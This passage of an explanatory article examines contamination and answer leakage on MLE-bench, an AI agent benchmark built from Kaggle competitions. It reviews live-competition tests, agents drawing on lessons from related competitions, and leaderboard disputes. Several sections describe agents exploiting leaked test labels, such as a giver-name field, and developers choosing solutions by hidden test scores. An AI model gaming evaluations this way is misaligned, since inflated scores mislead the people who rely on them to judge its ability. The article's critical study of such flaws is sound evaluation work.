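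Chan and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion of limitations, where they make no guarantees about future models and suggest regularly adding new competitions to stay ahead of contamination. In their 2025 conference slides, they listed contamination first among the benchmark's limitations and called it "still a worry".

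## What stronger agents and newer competitions show

Both tests of GPT-4o used past competitions, whose solutions might have been in its training data. Competitions held after a model's training offer a more direct check.

### Medals by competition date

Chan and colleagues plotted the medal rate on each competition against its end date. Their models won medals on competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled to win any on later ones. Contamination could produce this pattern, because people had less time to discuss and copy material about the later competitions before the models were trained. But Chan and colleagues point out that the later competitions are also often harder.

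The newer competitions' complexity ratings support the second explanation. Of the 75 competitions, eight ended after 2022. Five of these are rated high complexity and three medium, so none is among the 22 easiest. If GPT-4o with AIDE won medals at its average rates for those levels, it would win about 0.4 medals in one attempt at all eight. That is a medal rate of 5%, compared with 8.7% across all 75.

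Eight competitions are also too few to support a firm conclusion, because an agent tends to win medals in the same ones repeatedly. If GPT-4o had an 8.7% chance of a medal in every attempt at every competition, it would win at least one medal in 42% of competitions over six attempts. It actually did so in 17%. Most of its medals therefore came from a small group of competitions, and the eight recent ones could fall outside that group by chance.

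Agents could show the same trend without remembering any of the competitions, because their newer tools give them the largest advantage over entrants in the oldest ones. Comparing two models with different training cut-offs would be more informative than the chart. If contamination matters, the newer model should improve most on competitions that ended between the two cut-offs.

### An agent in live competitions

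Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CoMind*, entered an agent in eight Kaggle competitions that were still running. CoMind uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and divides the work among several copies of the model, which read public notebooks, propose ideas and write code. The table adds the medal that each position would earn under MLE-bench's cut-offs:

| Competition | Rank | Teams | Top % | Medal |
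|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | 0.2% | Gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | 2.5% | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | 4.4% | Silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | 5.9% | Gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 9.8% | Silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | 10.9% | Bronze |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 11.9% | Silver |
| DIG4BIO Raman | 22 | 167 | 13.2% | Silver |

CoMind's positions in all eight live competitions would earn medals, while it earned medals in 36% of MLE-bench's 75 past competitions. No winner had yet published a solution to the live competitions, so CoMind can't have memorized one. If its MLE-bench score had depended mainly on memorized solutions, it should have done much worse in the live competitions.

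However, the two results are not directly comparable. The live ranks come from unfinished contests, where rivals could still improve, and two of the contests had fewer than 70 teams. The tasks may also have been easier for an agent than those in MLE-bench. A high score on one set of competitions doesn't rule out inflation in the score on another.

CoMind also had help from other competitors. It beat the best public notebook in five of the eight competitions, so in the other three, submitting that notebook unchanged would have done at least as well. For MLE-bench, Li and colleagues similarly gave it discussions and notebooks published before each competition's deadline. They withheld public datasets because some of these, or models trained on them, might have included examples that MLE-bench now uses for testing.

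### Two competitions from 2024

In *AutoMind*, Luo, Ou and colleagues (2026) added two tasks from 2024 because models had probably seen many of MLE-bench's tasks during training. Most MLE-bench competitions date from before 2023, and several from 2018 or earlier. One new task was to match academic papers to their authors, and the other was to predict whether small molecules bind to proteins. The AutoMind agent can consult a library of research papers and 3,237 forum posts about 455 Kaggle competitions, but it filters out solutions to the competition it is attempting.

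With the model DeepSeek-V3, AutoMind scored higher on both tasks when it could use the library:

| Agent, using DeepSeek-V3 | Paper authorship (AUC) | Molecule binding (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| AutoMind without its library | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| AutoMind with its library | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Random guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5, so even the best agent in the table did poorly on the first task. Luo and colleagues report raw scores for these competitions, without comparing them with human entrants' scores. On 15 MLE-bench tasks, they report that AutoMind beat an average of 41% of human competitors with the library and 33% without it. Because the measures differ, we can't tell whether the agent did relatively worse on the newer tasks.

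The newer tasks may also have been partly familiar to the model, because the version of DeepSeek-V3 in the experiment dates from March 2025, after both contests had ended. The results still show that advice from other competitions and research papers can help on recent tasks.

### When public advice helps an agent

Li and colleagues tested whether AIDE, the scaffold used in GPT-4o's contamination tests, could benefit from public solutions. They ran it with o4-mini on 20 of MLE-bench's easiest competitions, allowing five hours for each. AIDE alone beat 51.2% of human competitors on average. A version that could retrieve popular discussions and notebooks beat 51.0%, and one that received a popular notebook for each new draft beat 46.9%.

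The results behind these averages vary widely by type of task. Retrieval raised AIDE's result from 48% to 69% on tabular data but lowered it from 61% to 34% on text classification. These groups had only four and three competitions, respectively, so some of the difference may be chance.

AIDE gains little on average from solutions it is given, so it may also gain little from solutions its model partly remembers. This is another possible explanation for GPT-4o's unchanged medal rate, since the model may have known useful material that AIDE didn't help it apply. An agent that makes better use of such material could be more affected by contamination. CoMind did substantially worse on the same 20 competitions when Li and colleagues removed its public resources.

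Models also don't always propose strong methods. In *MLE-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) observed language models proposing logistic regression, a simple statistical method, for one of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, which involves detecting toxic comments, even though much better text models are public. This suggests that a model doesn't automatically reproduce a winning approach, but one example can't show how often models fail to do so.

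The agent MLE-STAR searches the web for suitable models before it writes any code, then repeatedly refines the most important parts of its program. It won medals in 63.6% of attempts at the 22 easiest competitions, compared with 25.8% for the best alternative tested. The whole gain can't be attributed to the search, which is only one of several differences between the agents. Searching could also inflate scores in a new way, because a search for a good method may turn up the winning write-up for the same competition.

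### Lessons from related competitions

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, measured how much strategy knowledge helps when it comes only from other competitions. Their benchmark, MLE-InsightBench, groups 160 Kaggle competitions into 12 domains and sets aside one competition in each as a test. A separate agent read the winners' write-ups and code for the other 148 and condensed them into lessons, including a summary for each domain, advice from each competition, and general ways to diagnose and fix problems.

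Jin and colleagues removed any source competition that a test competition could have influenced, because excluding the test competitions by name would not have been enough. In one series of mathematics competitions, for example, a gold-medal notebook from the second contest reuses code from the winning solution to the first. The researchers also blocked links to the test competitions' solutions while the agent prepared the lessons, and gave the agent under test no web search.

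The agent under test used a DeepSeek model and attempted each of the 12 competitions six times per condition. Its average normalised score rose from 0.302 without lessons to 0.676 with them, an increase of 123.9%. The improvement was statistically significant in 11 of the 12.

The percentage can mislead, because this normalised score differs from the one in MLE-bench. A score of 0 is the worst result on a task among the runs in the main comparison, and 1 is the best, so a moderate improvement becomes a huge percentage when the baseline is close to the worst run. On a task about matching photographs of the same scene, the lessons raised the competition's accuracy measure by two thirds, from 21.1 to 35.2, but raised the normalised score by 681%.

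An energy forecasting task shows how a lesson can help. The agent had to predict customers' electricity use and production, but the latest customer data and correct answers always arrived two days late. In one run without lessons, its program relied on values that would not yet be available when it made real predictions. Its average error was 29 in its own validation test but 234 on the hidden test data. A run that followed the lessons and used only information available at the time had an average error of 32 in validation and 57 on the hidden test data.

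The four source competitions in that domain concerned COVID-19 cases, small businesses and retail sales, not energy. Checking when data becomes available is good practice generally, and it helped on a competition whose solutions did not contribute to the lessons. A model that learned this habit from Kaggle would have gained real ability.

### Separating expertise from contamination

Training on public Kaggle material can teach a model both such habits and facts about particular competitions. Suppose a winner of the energy competition had written a post warning about the two-day delay. A model trained on that post might learn to look for delays in other data, which is real expertise. It would also know about this trap in advance, which would help only on this competition and could inflate its score.

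An experiment could separate the benefit of transferable advice from the benefit of knowing a particular competition. One group of runs would receive lessons from related competitions, and another would receive the same lessons plus write-ups for the competition being attempted. The second group's extra gain would estimate the benefit of knowing that competition. Jin and colleagues compare six conditions, but none adds these write-ups, so their result measures the value of transferable advice and not the size of contamination.

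Their experiment suggests that a model can benefit from a post without remembering it in detail. The domain summaries alone produced nearly four fifths of the full gain, raising the average score to 0.595. When the agent could open the longer lessons on demand, it did so in only 19 of 72 runs. The familiarity score is poor at detecting a model that knows only the gist of a strategy. However, advice in a prompt is easier to use than advice absorbed in training, so remembered advice may not produce as large a gain.

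Jin and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. On the photograph-matching task, the lessons also raised this model's score, from 42.8, just below the gold-medal threshold of 43.34, to 52.0. This gain suggests that the model was not already applying everything useful in public Kaggle write-ups. On the other task, the gain was not statistically significant, and neither model reached the human median with or without lessons.

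Jin and colleagues acknowledge that both models may have seen solutions to the test competitions during training. They argue that this affects every condition equally and could inflate the absolute scores. The effect might not be quite equal, because a lesson could prompt a model to recall a solution it would otherwise not have used, and some of the apparent benefit of expertise would then come from memory.

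### Leaked answers in the task files

Leakage is another reason, besides memorization, to doubt the high scores on MLE-bench's leaderboard. OpenAI marks two entries from early 2026 as having known leakage, and both scored higher than the best unmarked entries, which scored 61.3%. Disarray, which combines four models from three companies, scored 77.8%, and LoongFlow, which uses a small Gemini model, scored 62.7%.

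The mark concerns test-label leakage, which occurs when files supplied with a task reveal the test answers. One example is random-acts-of-pizza, a competition to predict whether a person who asks for a free pizza on Reddit will get one. The data includes a field for the name of the person who provided the pizza, `giver_username_if_known`, and a name there reveals that the request succeeded. OpenAI says the field makes perfect prediction trivial and that the benchmark should drop the competition.

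An agent can find this leak by inspecting the data, even if its model has never read about the competition. Neither of the contamination tests run on GPT-4o would detect it. One measures how well the model predicts the competition's web pages, which doesn't affect the leak, and the other rewrites the competition's description, which leaves the field in the data. GPT-4o can't have exploited the leak often, because with AIDE it won medals in only 1.2% of its attempts at text classification, the category that includes the pizza competition.

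OpenAI lists three other competitions with similar faults, on smartphone locations, kidney images and hand gestures. In the first two, extra files make it easy to get a perfect or nearly perfect score. The four competitions together make up 5.3% of the benchmark, so these leaks could add at most 5.3 percentage points to an agent's medal rate. Disarray leads the best unmarked entries by 16.4 points, or about 12 competitions, so the listed leaks can't explain its whole lead.

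The absence of a mark is also only weak evidence that an agent didn't use leaked labels. OpenAI adds the mark when the agent's developers report such use, so the column depends on what they notice and disclose.

### Test-score feedback and the pause in submissions

An agent can also gain an unfair advantage if its developers let it see scores from the hidden test set while it works. It can then try many solutions and keep the one that scores best, even without seeing the test labels. On MLE-bench, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt, and at least one medal in 34.1% with eight. Choosing the best of eight attempts by their test scores would therefore roughly double its medal rate without any improvement in the model.

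Participants argued over such feedback in the discussions attached to leaderboard submissions. One of them, AtrixTang, said that it changes the task "from solving a problem to fitting an answer key", whether or not the developers disclose it. Critics also alleged that some agents that remained on the main leaderboard had used test scores.

A later entry, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), reports that OpenAI moved Disarray to a separate table because of test-set feedback and paused new submissions in April 2026. Jin and colleagues connect the pause to wider concerns about fairness, including agents that search the web or consult libraries that may contain solutions to the benchmark's competitions.

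The entry that warlockee submitted during the pause reports that an agent called Orze won medals in 20 of 22 easy competitions without test-set feedback. Orze won only silver in the pizza competition, which fits the claim that it didn't use the leaked field, since perfect predictions should win gold. But unlike OpenAI's list, the entry's list of 22 includes Spaceship Titanic, where Orze won gold, and omits a taxi-fare competition where it won no medal, which the entry attributes to a grading fault. On OpenAI's list, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4%, from a single run.

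OpenAI has postponed repairs to the faulty tasks so that existing leaderboard results remain comparable. It plans to release the fixes together in a second version of MLE-bench and label each result with the version used.
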